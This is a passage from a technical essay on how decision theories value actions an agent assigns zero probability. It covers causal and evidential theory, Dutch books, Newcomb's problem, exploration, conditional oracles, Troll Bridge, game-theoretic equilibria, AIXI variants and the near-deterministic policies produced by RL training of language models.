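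V(A and K) = Σ P(W given A and K) × V(W),

where each W is a possible world, a complete way things might be. If A has probability zero, so does "A and K", and the ratio for P(W given A and K) is 0/0. Conditioning has come back inside the causal formula.

Suppose the student thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the exam is easy and a 0.2 chance that it's hard. If she studied, she would have a 95% chance of passing an easy exam and a 70% chance of passing a hard one. Studying is worth 0.55 if the exam is easy and −1.7 if it is hard, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × (−1.7) = 0.1. But she is certain that she won't study, so P(study and easy) is 0, and she can't get the 95% by dividing P(study, easy and pass) by it. If K specifies only that the exam is easy, she needs a Popper function or some other source for the figure. If K also specifies that studying would give her a 95% chance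 of passing, she can use that chance directly.

Even the chances may be indeterminate. Joyce and the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel allow for this with a method called imaging, in which each possible world passes its probability to worlds where the agent performs A. Gallow writes the result as

P^A(C) = Σ P(W) × W^A(C),

where W^A(C) is the share of W's probability that goes to worlds where C is true. This formula doesn't divide by P(A) either, but someone has to supply the shares. Joyce gives only limits for cases of indeterminacy. The probability of C must be at least the expected chance that C would have if the agent did A, and at most one minus the expected chance that "not C" would have.

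Suppose the student is 50% confident that studying would give her a 0.9 chance of passing and 50% confident that there is no definite chance. Joyce's limits for her probability of passing are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Studying could then be worth anything from −3.95 to 0.55. Not studying is worth −0.6, so causal reasoning doesn't settle which she should prefer.

### If the act counts as news

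The causal formulas avoid the ratio partly because they use the agent's beliefs from before she acts. The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2007 that she should sometimes use the causal beliefs she will have after she acts. In his example, as Fusco tells it, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and she wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A brain lesion causes murderous tendencies and also spoils aim. Mary is fairly confident that her aim is good, and she thinks she probably won't shoot.

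Suppose Mary has a 10% chance of having the lesion. People with it shoot half the time and always miss, while people without it shoot 1% of the time and always hit. Her probability for "if I were to shoot, I would hit" is 90%. But if she does shoot, she probably has the lesion, and her probability for the same counterfactual falls to 0.009 / 0.059, or about 15%. Egan thinks she should use the lower figure and not shoot.

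Fusco, building on a proof by Gibbard and Harper, shows that this lower figure is just Jeffrey's conditional probability. By the ratio formula,

P(A □→ S, given A) = P((A □→ S) and A) / P(A).

When A is true, A □→ S and S have the same truth value, so the right-hand side equals P(S and A) / P(A), which is P(S given A). She proves a similar result for Lewis's version with chances. A causal theorist who follows Egan therefore gets both Jeffrey's values and his restriction. If Mary is certain that she won't shoot, she can still have a 0.9 probability that she would hit if she did, but the 15% becomes 0/0.

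### Acts that nobody selects

Sjölander's paper compares decision theories by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could make a whole population follow each one. The main results depend heavily on the assumption that each agent has a correct model of whatever expectation its theory uses, for every possible act, including acts the theory never selects.

Under this assumption, Sjölander proves that EDT and CDT each select a single act for everyone. If the decision theory affects utility only through the act, CDT does at least as well as EDT. Once everyone follows CDT, nobody performs the other acts, but the agents still need correct values for them. The structural equations define those values, and the paper assumes that the agents know them but doesn't explain how they found out.

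EDT also has a problem because it values acts by conditional expectations, which are undefined for acts with probability zero. In a population where some people smoke and others don't, both expectations are defined. But if everyone already follows EDT with correct models, they all take the same act, so every other act has probability zero and there is no true conditional expectation for their models to match. Sjölander states no positivity condition that would exclude this case.

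Sjölander notices a "touch of circularity" in having agents choose by an expectation that presupposes their choices. He answers that the model first exists in the agent's mind and causes the act, and reality may then match the model. This works only for the act that people select, because an act nobody performs has no outcome to compare with the model. Sjölander adds that the causal expectation avoids the circularity because the utility an act would produce is well-defined before anyone acts.

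The paper's own proposal, personal decision theory, requires even more knowledge. Each agent maximises its own counterfactual utility instead of a population average. Suppose 60% of people get utility 1 from smoking and 0 from not smoking, and the other 40% get the reverse. Under CDT, everyone smokes, for an average utility of 0.6, while under personal decision theory each person does what suits them, for an average of 1. But each person must know exactly what would have happened under the act they didn't take, which nobody observes.

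### Demski's Dutch book

Demski's bets about cosmic rays were one instance of a general argument that causal values for rare acts must agree with conditional expectations, even if the causal values come from outside the agent's ordinary probabilities. If the two disagree, the agent is open to a Dutch book, a series of bets that it willingly accepts and that together guarantee a loss.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* starts with a man who believes that Death awaits him in whichever of two cities he picks. Following CDT, he picks each with probability one half, and while deciding he expects a 50% chance of escape. A bookmaker lets him add a side bet to his choice, which costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. By causal reasoning the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he takes it. The bookmaker then offers him 0.5 if he agrees to hand over 3 should he survive. He accepts, because once he has chosen a city he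 is sure that Death is waiting for him there. The two payments of 3 cancel if he survives, so he loses 0.5 whether he survives or not.

Demski later gave a more general version. Let p be the probability of an act A, c its causal expectation and e its conditional expectation, and suppose c is higher than e. (If e is higher, the bookmaker reverses the bet.) Before the decision, the bookmaker sells the agent a certificate that pays c − U if the agent performs A, where U is the utility it then gets, and pays nothing otherwise. The agent is betting on its ordinary beliefs at this stage, so it values the certificate at

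p × (c − e)

and will pay any smaller price, say 2d. While it is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for d. The agent now reasons causally. If it performs A, it expects the certificate to pay c − c = 0, and if it does anything else the certificate is void. So it sells, and has lost d whichever act it chooses.

If p is zero, e is undefined. The argument still fails if e is defined another way, such as with a Popper function, because p × (c − e) is zero and the agent won't pay anything for the certificate. The bookmaker could instead pay the agent to take on a bet about A and later charge it to cancel, but the agent doesn't perform A, so the bet is void and the agent keeps the payment. The bookmaker would profit only if the agent performed A, which the agent was certain it wouldn't do.

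Under the formula, the agent can't lose more than p × (c − e) on one certificate, so its losses shrink as the act becomes less probable. If the two expectations differ by 10, it can lose almost 5 on an act with probability one half, but only a hundred-thousandth on an act with probability one in a million. Demski clarifies in a comment that he holds the difference between the expectations constant as the probability falls. If the difference grew as fast as the probability shrank, the loss would stay the same.

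The source of the probability of A also matters. Suppose a random device sometimes forces the agent to perform A, whatever it has chosen. The agent can then choose to perform another act and sell the certificate, and it will still hold the certificate whenever the device overrides that choice, so it no longer loses in every case. Demski replies that a decision theory should also give good advice to agents that don't follow it, and that CDT still recommends the losing trades.

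The cosmic-ray case began as a commenter's objection to this argument under Demski's post. The commenter tried to exploit the agent with a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit by a ray. With this bet, going right is worth 12 − 10 − 1 = 1, compared with 0 for going left. The agent now goes right by choice, so a right turn is no longer a sign of a ray, and the gap between causal and conditional expectations that the bet was meant to exploit disappears. The commenter concluded that the argument works in the case of Death and the two cities, but not in every case where the two expectations differ.

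Demski answered with much smaller bets, which don't change the agent's choice but still make it lose the 0.9 millionths already described. So the objection doesn't defeat the argument for acts with positive probability, but it does limit the stakes the bookmaker can choose, because a large enough bet changes what the agent does and therefore what the act is evidence of. Demski suggested keeping each bet smaller than the difference in utility between the acts, though he doubted this would always be enough.

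*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a scenario in which a single choice recommended by causal decision theory (CDT) loses money on average, and extends it to a Dutch book with bets at different times. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) combines betting arguments about the Sleeping Beauty puzzle and argues that CDT fails because it lets the values of outcomes that the agent's knowledge rules out influence a decision.

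That diagnosis need not threaten a theory that values acts of probability zero. The student is certain that "study and pass" won't happen, but only because she is certain that she won't study. She still thinks she might pass if she did. In some other cases, the agent is certain that an act and an outcome won't occur together, whichever act it chooses. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about these cases.

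### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You may take one closed box, or that box and a second one containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. If you think the prediction is 99% likely to be right whichever you do, and you value only the money, then

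V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

Under EDT, you should take one box. Under CDT, you hold the contents fixed, because your choice can't change them. If q is your probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so you should take both.

Now suppose you are certain that you will take both boxes. Jeffrey's ratio then leaves the value of taking one box undefined. You are 99% confident that the predictor foresaw your choice, so q is 0.01, and CDT values taking one box at $10,000. An evidentialist can accept that you would expect this amount if something intervened to change your act and left the prediction alone. But the evidentialist says that if you take one box, you will do so in the ordinary way, as the kind of person the predictor usually recognises, and should expect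 to find the million. Intervention removes the link between your act and whatever the predictor relied on, and for an evidentialist that link is part of the reason to take one box. A Popper function that kept the predictor's accuracy at 99% would instead extend Jeffrey's theory by valuing the act at $990,000, which is $980,000 more than CDT's value.

Some philosophers, as Schwarz explains in *A dutch book against CDT?*, hold that deliberating agents should regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past. The million is then equally likely given either act, so both EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes. Evidentialists often reply that people who take one box end up richer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, answers that for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other, and describes a series of choices in which EDT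 predictably does worse than CDT.

Sjölander intervenes on the agent's decision theory instead of its act and finds that either theory can do better in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows, changing the theory also changes the prediction. Let Δ be the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes. With correct models and an accurate enough predictor, CDT agents take both boxes and EDT agents take one. CDT then does better on average only if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, here 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001. EDT does better if Δ is above this threshold, which requires the predictor to be only slightly sensitive to the agent's theory.

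The same choice of intervention arises for a trained policy that always takes both boxes, if the predictor inspects the policy's parameters. If an engineer overrides a single action after the prediction, the agent takes one box and probably finds it empty. If the engineer instead retrains the policy to take one box before the predictor inspects it, the agent probably finds the million. Both interventions give a value to an act the original policy never takes, but the values differ, so the engineer has to decide whether to change the action or the policy that produces it.

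## Giving every action some probability

Causal decision theory doesn't condition on the act, so it never divides by the act's probability. Keeping Jeffrey's formula requires that this probability never be zero. The agent can either take every act occasionally at random or believe that it might take any act, even if it never does. Both approaches make the formula defined, but the resulting value depends on where the act's probability came from.

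### Exploring at random

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a simple version called epsilon exploration, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability ε. When it considers an action it wouldn't normally take, it can look at what happened when simpler versions of itself took that action at random.

Exploration loses utility whenever the explored act is worse than the usual one. Suppose the usual act is worth 5 and an alternative is worth −100. An agent that tries the alternative once in a thousand decisions loses 105 each time, or about 0.1 per decision. Exploring less often reduces the loss per decision but not the loss per observation. Ten observations lose the agent 1,050 whether it collects them over ten thousand decisions or ten million. If the alternative could destroy the agent, even one observation may be too many.

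Exploration also changes what an action is evidence of. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor always knows what the agent normally does but can't foresee its random experiments. If the agent normally takes both boxes, the closed box is always empty. When it takes only that box as an experiment, it gets nothing, so taking one box has a conditional expected utility of 0, compared with $1,000 for taking both. If the agent normally takes one box, the closed box always contains $1,000,000, and taking both as an experiment pays $1,001,000. The agent therefore switches to taking both, and once the predictor knows about the switch, the agent gets only $1,000 each time.

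Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that a reinforcement learner that chooses by estimating the value of each action can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Ratifiable here means that the policy chooses only actions that are optimal given that policy. In the Newcomb case, the random experiments break the link between the act and the prediction, much as an intervention would, so Jeffrey's formula gives the causal answer. If the predictor could foresee the experiments too, taking one box would be worth $1,000,000 even to an agent that normally takes both.

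### Conditional oracles

An agent may be able to get the benefit of exploring without taking any bad actions, by working out what would be true if it were slightly less certain of its choice. Jessica Taylor builds an evidential agent this way in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. An agent that is certain that it will take a five-dollar bill can assign any value to taking a ten instead. Taylor notices that this is extremely unstable, because the agent's estimates become correct as soon as it gives taking the ten any probability.

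In Taylor's model, the agent and its world are programs that may use randomness and always return 0 or 1. The world program returns 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, and it can represent a utility between 0 and 1 by returning 1 with that probability. Programs can consult a conditional oracle, a function that takes any event E and two conditions C and D and reports whether P(E given C) or P(E given D) is greater. If they are equal, it may give either answer. The agent uses the oracle to check whether a good outcome is more probable given that it takes the ten or given that it takes the five, and follows the answer.

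The queries concern programs that themselves consult the oracle, so the answers affect the probabilities they are about. Taylor therefore works with probability distributions over oracles. One distribution "weakly leads to" another if oracles drawn from the second correctly answer queries about programs that consult oracles drawn from the first. A distribution that weakly leads to itself is accurate about itself. But if a condition has probability zero, any answer counts as correct, so a distribution under which the agent always takes the five can still weakly lead to itself.

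To exclude it, Taylor starts from fully mixed distributions, which give every possible oracle a positive probability. A distribution D "leads to" D′ if there are fully mixed distributions approaching D that weakly lead to distributions approaching D′. (D′ can also be a weighted average of several such limits.) A distribution is reflective if it leads to itself. Taylor then proves five theorems:

- Theorem 1: For a fully mixed distribution, "leads to" and "weakly leads to" are the same relation.
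- Theorem 2: If one distribution leads to another, it also weakly leads to it. Taking limits therefore never permits a wrong answer to a query that has a right one.
- Theorem 3: A reflective distribution exists. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which game theorists use to prove that games have equilibria.
- Theorem 4: In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the ten under every reflective distribution.
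- Theorem 5: The same kind of agent takes the best of three bills in one particular three-action problem.

The proof of Theorem 4 uses a fully mixed distribution, under which some oracles make the agent take the ten and others make it take the five, so both acts have positive probability. A good outcome has probability 1 given the ten and 0 given the five. Any oracle that is accurate about a fully mixed distribution therefore makes the agent take the ten, and so does any limit or average of such oracles. The agent ends up taking the five with probability zero, so it loses no utility to exploration.

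A more direct approach is to have the agent take any action to which its model assigns probability zero. This resembles the chicken rule for agents that reason by proof, under which an agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. A commenter on Taylor's post warns that exact queries about probability zero can produce a liar's paradox. Suppose an agent takes A if and only if its model assigns A probability zero. Then no answer the model gives is accurate, because the agent takes A if the probability is zero and never takes A if it is above zero.

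Taylor's limits work for five-and-ten because the ten pays more whatever causes the agent to take it. With more actions, the kind of noise can matter. Taylor handles three actions by splitting the agent into two parts. The first takes one option or passes control to the second, which chooses between the other two. A comment under the post describes a case where this fails. The first part chooses between a utility of 0 and passing control, and the second chooses between utilities of 1/2 and 1. The agent can get stuck with the first part always passing control and the second always choosing 1/2.

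To see how, suppose that in the nearby distributions there is a probability ε that the first part takes 0 and the second part would have chosen 1, and a probability ε² that the first part passes control and the second part chooses 1. Given that the second part chooses 1, the expected utility is

ε² / (ε + ε²) = ε / (1 + ε),

which goes to zero as ε does. Choosing 1/2 is worth almost 1/2, so the second part chooses that. In the limit, the first part takes 0 with probability zero, yet the possibility still determines what the second part does. The comment calls this an irrational threat and considers it a serious problem for decisions made in several steps.

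Conditional oracles also don't remove faults in the world itself. One example is the agent that can go left and pay a toll of 50, or go right at a cost of 10, and that a cosmic ray sometimes sends right. In the nearby distributions, the chance of a ray stays at one in a million while the chance that a different oracle answer sends the agent right shrinks to zero. If the agent conditions on the outward turn, the value of going right approaches −1,010. An agent that always goes left and pays the toll is therefore still consistent with a reflective distribution.

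### Troll Bridge

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* says that even if an act has positive probability, its conditional value "may give nonsensical answers if you almost certainly don't take the act". Demski's *Troll Bridge* gives an example from logic, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if the bridge holds, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove a contradiction, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The logic is consistent, so crossing would be safe. The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is worth more than staying.

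Suppose the agent's logic can prove "if I cross, I get −10", and suppose the agent crosses anyway. Then it must also have proved "if I cross, I get 10". Together, these two statements imply that the agent doesn't cross. But the logic can also prove that the agent does cross, by following its program step by step. The logic is therefore inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

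This argument shows that the sentence "if I cross, I get −10" is true if it is provable. The agent can carry out the argument in its own logic, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the sentence itself. The agent therefore doesn't cross.

Assigning a positive probability to crossing doesn't help if all of that probability comes from cases where crossing ends badly. Suppose the agent assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to its logic being inconsistent and believes it would cross only in that case. Jeffrey's formula then gives crossing a value of exactly −10.

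Demski compares this to the smoking case, in which an evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking is evidence of an underlying condition. Likewise, the agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing is evidence of inconsistency. He finds the refusal nonsensical and concludes that the agent reasons wrongly about the act it doesn't take. The agent is right that it would cross only if its logic had failed, but only because it refuses to cross in every other case, and crossing can't make a consistent logic inconsistent.

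An agent that explores can fall into a similar trap. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses as a random experiment. An agent that normally stays put crosses only as an experiment, so it sees an explosion every time and values crossing at −10. Further experiments won't raise that value, because each one ends in another explosion. If an agent normally crosses and only 1% of its crossings are experiments, it values crossing at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. Taylor lists as an open question whether a problem like Troll Bridge also defeats the conditional-oracle agent.

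### Mistakes in games

Game theorists have a similar problem with moves that nobody makes. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A threat can keep an equilibrium in place without anyone carrying it out, even if carrying it out would be foolish. The economist Reinhard Selten had introduced perfect equilibrium to exclude such threats. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he concluded that his definition didn't remove every difficulty with the unreached parts of a game and proposed a new one.

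Under Selten's new definition, players may make mistakes, so every possible move has at least a small probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in games with such mistakes as their probabilities go to zero. Taylor compares the conditional-oracle agent to this idea.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a related concept, sequential equilibrium, which specifies the players' beliefs as well as their strategies. Each player's move must be best given her beliefs at that point in the game. The beliefs must be limits of those Bayes' rule would give if every move had positive probability. This requirement is weaker than Selten's, because the strategies need to be best only in the limit, not while mistakes still have positive probability.

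Neither definition fixes how likely one mistake is compared with another, and this can determine what a player should do. Suppose Ann can stop a game and take 2, or continue by playing Left or Right. If she continues, Bob guesses which she played, and he gets 1 if he is correct and 0 otherwise. If Ann plays Right, she gets 1 whatever Bob guesses. If she plays Left, she gets 3 if Bob guesses Left and 0 if he guesses Right.

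Suppose Bob expects Ann to stop. If she continues, he assumes that she made a mistake and guesses the more likely one.

| Chance of Left by mistake | Chance of Right by mistake | Bob's probability for Left | Bob's guess | Ann's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε² | Close to 1 | Left | Left, for 3 |
| 2ε | ε | 2/3 | Left | Left, for 3 |
| ε | 2ε | 1/3 | Right | Stop, for 2 |
| ε² | ε | Close to 0 | Right | Stop, for 2 |

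In all four rows, both mistakes become as rare as we like when ε shrinks. Stopping is still both trembling-hand perfect and sequential, because each definition requires only that *some* pattern of mistakes supports it. The supporting pattern is rather odd, though. Ann might do better by playing Left than by stopping, but never by playing Right, so Bob would guess Left if he thought she had continued on purpose.

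Allowing for mistakes can also make a player worry about her own mistakes. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, note that Selten's perfect equilibria are admissible if each player chooses a whole strategy at once, but not always if the definition applies to each move separately in a game with several moves. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some.

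Suppose Ann can accept a prize of 1 now, which she gets unless Bob slips, or wait and press a button that always pays 1. Waiting and pressing that button pays the same as accepting now if Bob doesn't slip, and more if he does. But if Ann thinks she has a 1% chance of pressing a wrong button that pays nothing, and Bob has a 0.01% chance of slipping, waiting is worth 0.99 and accepting now is worth 0.9999. She accepts now, and she would do the same if both chances were a million times smaller. So an agent that assigns some probability to its future mistakes may choose its actions to avoid mistakes it will never make.

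### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

An agent can assign positive probability to an action even if it would never take it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use this approach for an agent that alternates between taking actions and receiving percepts (observations). A hidden state of the environment may influence both the actions and the percepts. The agent has a probability model of the hidden state, its percepts and its own actions.

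Everitt and colleagues require the model to be action-positive, meaning that each action has a positive probability in every hidden state, after any history that could occur in that state. They explain that the agent couldn't condition on an action with zero probability, and so couldn't deliberate about it. Their version of Newcomb's problem therefore has to give the predictor some chance of error. With a perfect predictor, the agent could never take one box in the state where that box is empty.

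In their setup, the agent's actual policy is deterministic, so the agent's model assigns positive probability to actions the agent will never take. They accept this mismatch and assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent. This assumption is important because the model's predictions about what would follow an untaken action determine that action's value.

When an agent makes a series of decisions, evidential decision theory has two natural extensions. An action-evidential agent conditions on the history so far, h, and on its next action, a:

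V(h, a) = Σ P(e given h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

where the sum runs over the possible next percepts e, and the last term is the value of continuing with the policy from there. A policy-evidential agent conditions on what its policy would have it do for the rest of its life as well.

Their example involves a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it doesn't, it may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent notes at the start that it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one. This is evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, so it doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't treat its choice about the kitten as evidence until it meets one, so it sees the doctor. Causal decision theory has no such split because a causal agent doesn't treat its own future actions as evidence.

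Conditioning on improbable plans can have strange effects. Suppose rain has probability 1/2, and the agent plans something that its model gives probability 0.01 if it rains and something that has probability 0.99 if it doesn't. Given this policy, the probability of rain is

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.01.

Everitt and colleagues argue that their theory wouldn't recommend most plans to do something out of character whenever it rains, even if the agent dislikes rain and such a plan seems to make rain unlikely. Most of these plans aren't time-consistent, because if it did rain, the agent would usually prefer to do something else.

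A policy can still have probability zero when every action has a positive probability. Suppose the model gives each action that a policy prescribes a probability of 0.99. The probability of following the policy for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%, and for an infinite number of steps it is zero. Everitt and colleagues note that policies with infinite lifetimes typically have probability zero (measure zero), and they avoid the problem by giving the agent a finite lifetime. The probability of an infinite policy can stay positive if the probabilities of its actions approach 1 fast enough. For example, if they are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, their infinite product is 1/2. But few policies will match the model's predictions that well, and an agent that compares policies needs values for the others too.

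### A grain of uncertainty

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes the positivity requirement part of an agent's beliefs about the world as a whole. Each hypothesis, called a universe, gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent is part of the world it is learning about. The agent's overall prediction, ρ, is an average of many universes, weighted by how much the agent believes in each.

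To choose a policy π, the agent replaces ρ's predictions about its own actions with π but keeps ρ's predictions about percepts. The probability of a history is then

ρ^π = Π π(aₜ given h) × ρ(eₜ given h, aₜ),

where the product runs over the time steps t, and h is the history before each step. The best response is the policy with the highest expected reward under this distribution.

The agent has to compare all policies, including ones that take actions to which ρ gives probability zero. After such an action, ρ(eₜ given h, aₜ) is 0/0, so the policy's value is undefined and the agent can't tell which policy is best. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require ρ to give a positive probability to every finite history and every action that could follow it, a condition they call a "grain of uncertainty" (Definition 3.1).

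To give every action some probability, it is enough to include one universe in which every action and percept is chosen uniformly at random. With two actions and two percepts, this universe gives each history of t steps a probability of (1/4)ᵗ. If it has weight 0.001, the mixture ρ gives every ten-step history a probability of at least about one in a billion, since the other universes can only add to this.

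A grain of uncertainty only ensures that the ratios are defined. A grain of truth is a different condition, which requires ρ to give enough weight to the universe the agent is in. Under that condition, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually unfolds.

Whether the act's probability affects its value depends on how beliefs about the agent and its environment are related. Any universe that gives every history a positive probability can be split into a policy π and an environment ν. Meulemans and colleagues call the agent's beliefs decoupled if each universe's weight is the weight of its policy multiplied by the weight of its environment. For a single step, we then have

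ρ(e given a) = [Σ w(π) π(a)] × [Σ w(ν) ν(e given a)] / [Σ w(π) π(a)] = Σ w(ν) ν(e given a).

The sum over policies is the probability of the act, and it cancels, as it did when the delivery van's route was independent of the trains. Proposition 3.17 extends this to whole histories, so an agent with decoupled beliefs behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, which has separate beliefs about its environment and updates them only on percepts.

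Coupled beliefs matter when an agent meets others like itself. In the twins case, an agent with coupled beliefs can treat acting nice as evidence that its twin will act nice too, whereas an agent with decoupled beliefs can't, so it acts nasty. The same coupling also makes the value of an untaken act depend on which hypotheses predict that act.

### When a random universe sets the value

The random universe can have much more influence than its weight suggests. Meulemans and colleagues don't make this claim, but the following example derives it by applying the update rule they use to a deliberately narrow set of hypotheses.

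Suppose an agent can take A or B. The random universe has weight 0.001 and gives each action probability 1/2. Every other hypothesis says that the agent is certain to take B. Then

P(A) = 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.0005

P(random universe given A) = 0.0005 / 0.0005 = 1.

Given that it takes A, the agent is certain that it is in the random universe, even though it started out 99.9% confident that it wasn't. If rewards in that universe are 0 or 1 with equal probability, A has an expected utility of 0.5, regardless of what the agent believes about its actual surroundings.

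If B is worth 0.6 in the other hypotheses, the agent takes B, even if A would actually give a reward of 1. If B is worth 0.4, the agent takes A, even if A actually gives 0. Lowering the random universe's weight to one in a billion changes neither choice, because the probability of the random universe given A is still 1. Once the agent has taken A, it has ruled out every other hypothesis, so it expects random rewards from then on, whatever it sees.

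The example still works if the other hypotheses give A a tiny probability instead of zero. Suppose they give A a probability of one in a billion and assign it a value of 1. They then account for only about two millionths of A's total probability, so A is still worth at most 0.500002.

The expected utility of A does depend on which hypotheses predict it. Suppose we take a weight of 0.001 from the hypotheses that predict B and give it to a new one, in which the agent acts at random but the environment is normal and A has utility 1. Given A, this hypothesis and the random universe are equally likely, so the expected utility of A is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Decoupled beliefs go further by combining every policy with every environment in proportion to their weights, so that taking A is not evidence that the environment is random.

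Meulemans and colleagues eventually propose a far wider set of hypotheses. It includes every computable universe, with more weight on simpler ones, so many universes besides the random one would predict A. But if beliefs are coupled, A's value still comes mainly from the universes that make A likely, and these may be poor guides to the universe the agent is in.

### Joint AIXI

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study what such an agent could learn. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI plans with a weighted average of a broad class of environments that includes all computable ones, but it treats its own actions as coming from outside the environment. Their variant, joint AIXI, predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence.

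Joint AIXI makes these predictions with the universal distribution, which can be built from all the programs that produce sequences, with shorter programs getting more weight. Every finite sequence is the start of some program's output, so every finite history has a positive probability, including histories in which the agent does something it never actually does. All of joint AIXI's conditional probabilities are therefore defined. But the component distributions can have any positive weights that meet some technical conditions, so two universal distributions can disagree about what would follow an untaken action.

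An action changes joint AIXI's beliefs about its environment, because component distributions that predicted the action gain weight. Wyeth and Hutter also describe an alternative, which they call arguably more natural, where the components' weights depend only on how well they predict percepts. In the random-universe example, suppose again that the other hypotheses give A a one-in-a-billion chance and predict that it yields 1. Under the alternative, those hypotheses keep their combined weight of 0.999 when the agent considers A, so A is worth 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.9995, compared with about 0.5 under joint AIXI's rule. Even under the alternative, each component must give A a positive probability, or its own prediction for A would be undefined.

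Predictions can be defined without being accurate. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which each percept copies the action before it. They adapt an earlier theorem to prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns this rule. At infinitely many steps, it gives the correct percept a probability below some fixed number less than 1. The probability it gives the whole series of percepts goes to zero, whereas AIXI's usual predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

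No computer program could generate such a sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's own actions are also harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Its hypotheses may therefore not include the sequence it is trying to learn about.

Normalising the predictor's probabilities is a small change that gives a better result. The universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Normalisation divides each probability by their total. For example, if the probabilities of 1 and 0 are 0.3 and 0.1, dividing by 0.4 gives 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in any deterministic environment in their class, the normalised predictor's probability for the correct next percept approaches 1 as the history grows, whatever actions the agent takes. They don't know whether anything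 similar holds for environments that involve chance, and they think it unlikely.

Joint AIXI might also never produce any of the troublesome action sequences, so the negative theorem doesn't prove that it would behave badly. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using reflective oracles to construct a set of hypotheses that includes the agent itself. Reflective oracles are related to Taylor's conditional oracles and answer questions about programs that consult them. Even the positive theorem for joint AIXI covers only the percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes. If the agent always chooses action 1, the predictor learns that percept 1 follows it. The predictor also has a defined prediction at every step for what would follow action 0, but the theorem doesn't guarantee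 that this prediction is correct.

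## What training data say about actions the policy does not take

If an agent gives every action a positive probability, Jeffrey's formula gives every action a value, but that value can be wrong. Checking it requires records of what happened after the action. Training tends to make those records scarce for most actions, because it leads the policy to take a few actions very often and the rest rarely or never.

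### How training makes a policy near-deterministic

Reinforcement learning changes a policy so that it earns more reward. When developers train a language model this way, they often add a penalty for departing from the model they started with. For a single decision, training then tries to maximise

Σ π(a) × r(a) − β × Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / π₀(a)),

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

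π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β).

Suppose two actions start at 50% each and earn rewards of 1 and 0. If β, the weight on the KL penalty for departing from the starting policy, is 1, the worse action keeps a 27% chance. If β is 0.05, its chance falls to about two in a billion. An action that starts at exactly zero stays there, however much reward it would earn. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat agents that trade reward against such a penalty as "near-rational" and note that many training pipelines for language models have this form.

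The formula describes the best policy under the objective, but actual training works from samples. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, explain that the usual algorithms update a policy only through the actions it samples. If an action does badly in its first few trials, the policy samples it less, so the action has fewer chances to recover. Early luck can therefore leave the policy using only one of two equally good methods of solving a problem.

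GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, samples several answers to a question and raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answers that score above the group's average. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and identified these tokens as the main cause of the model's loss of variety.

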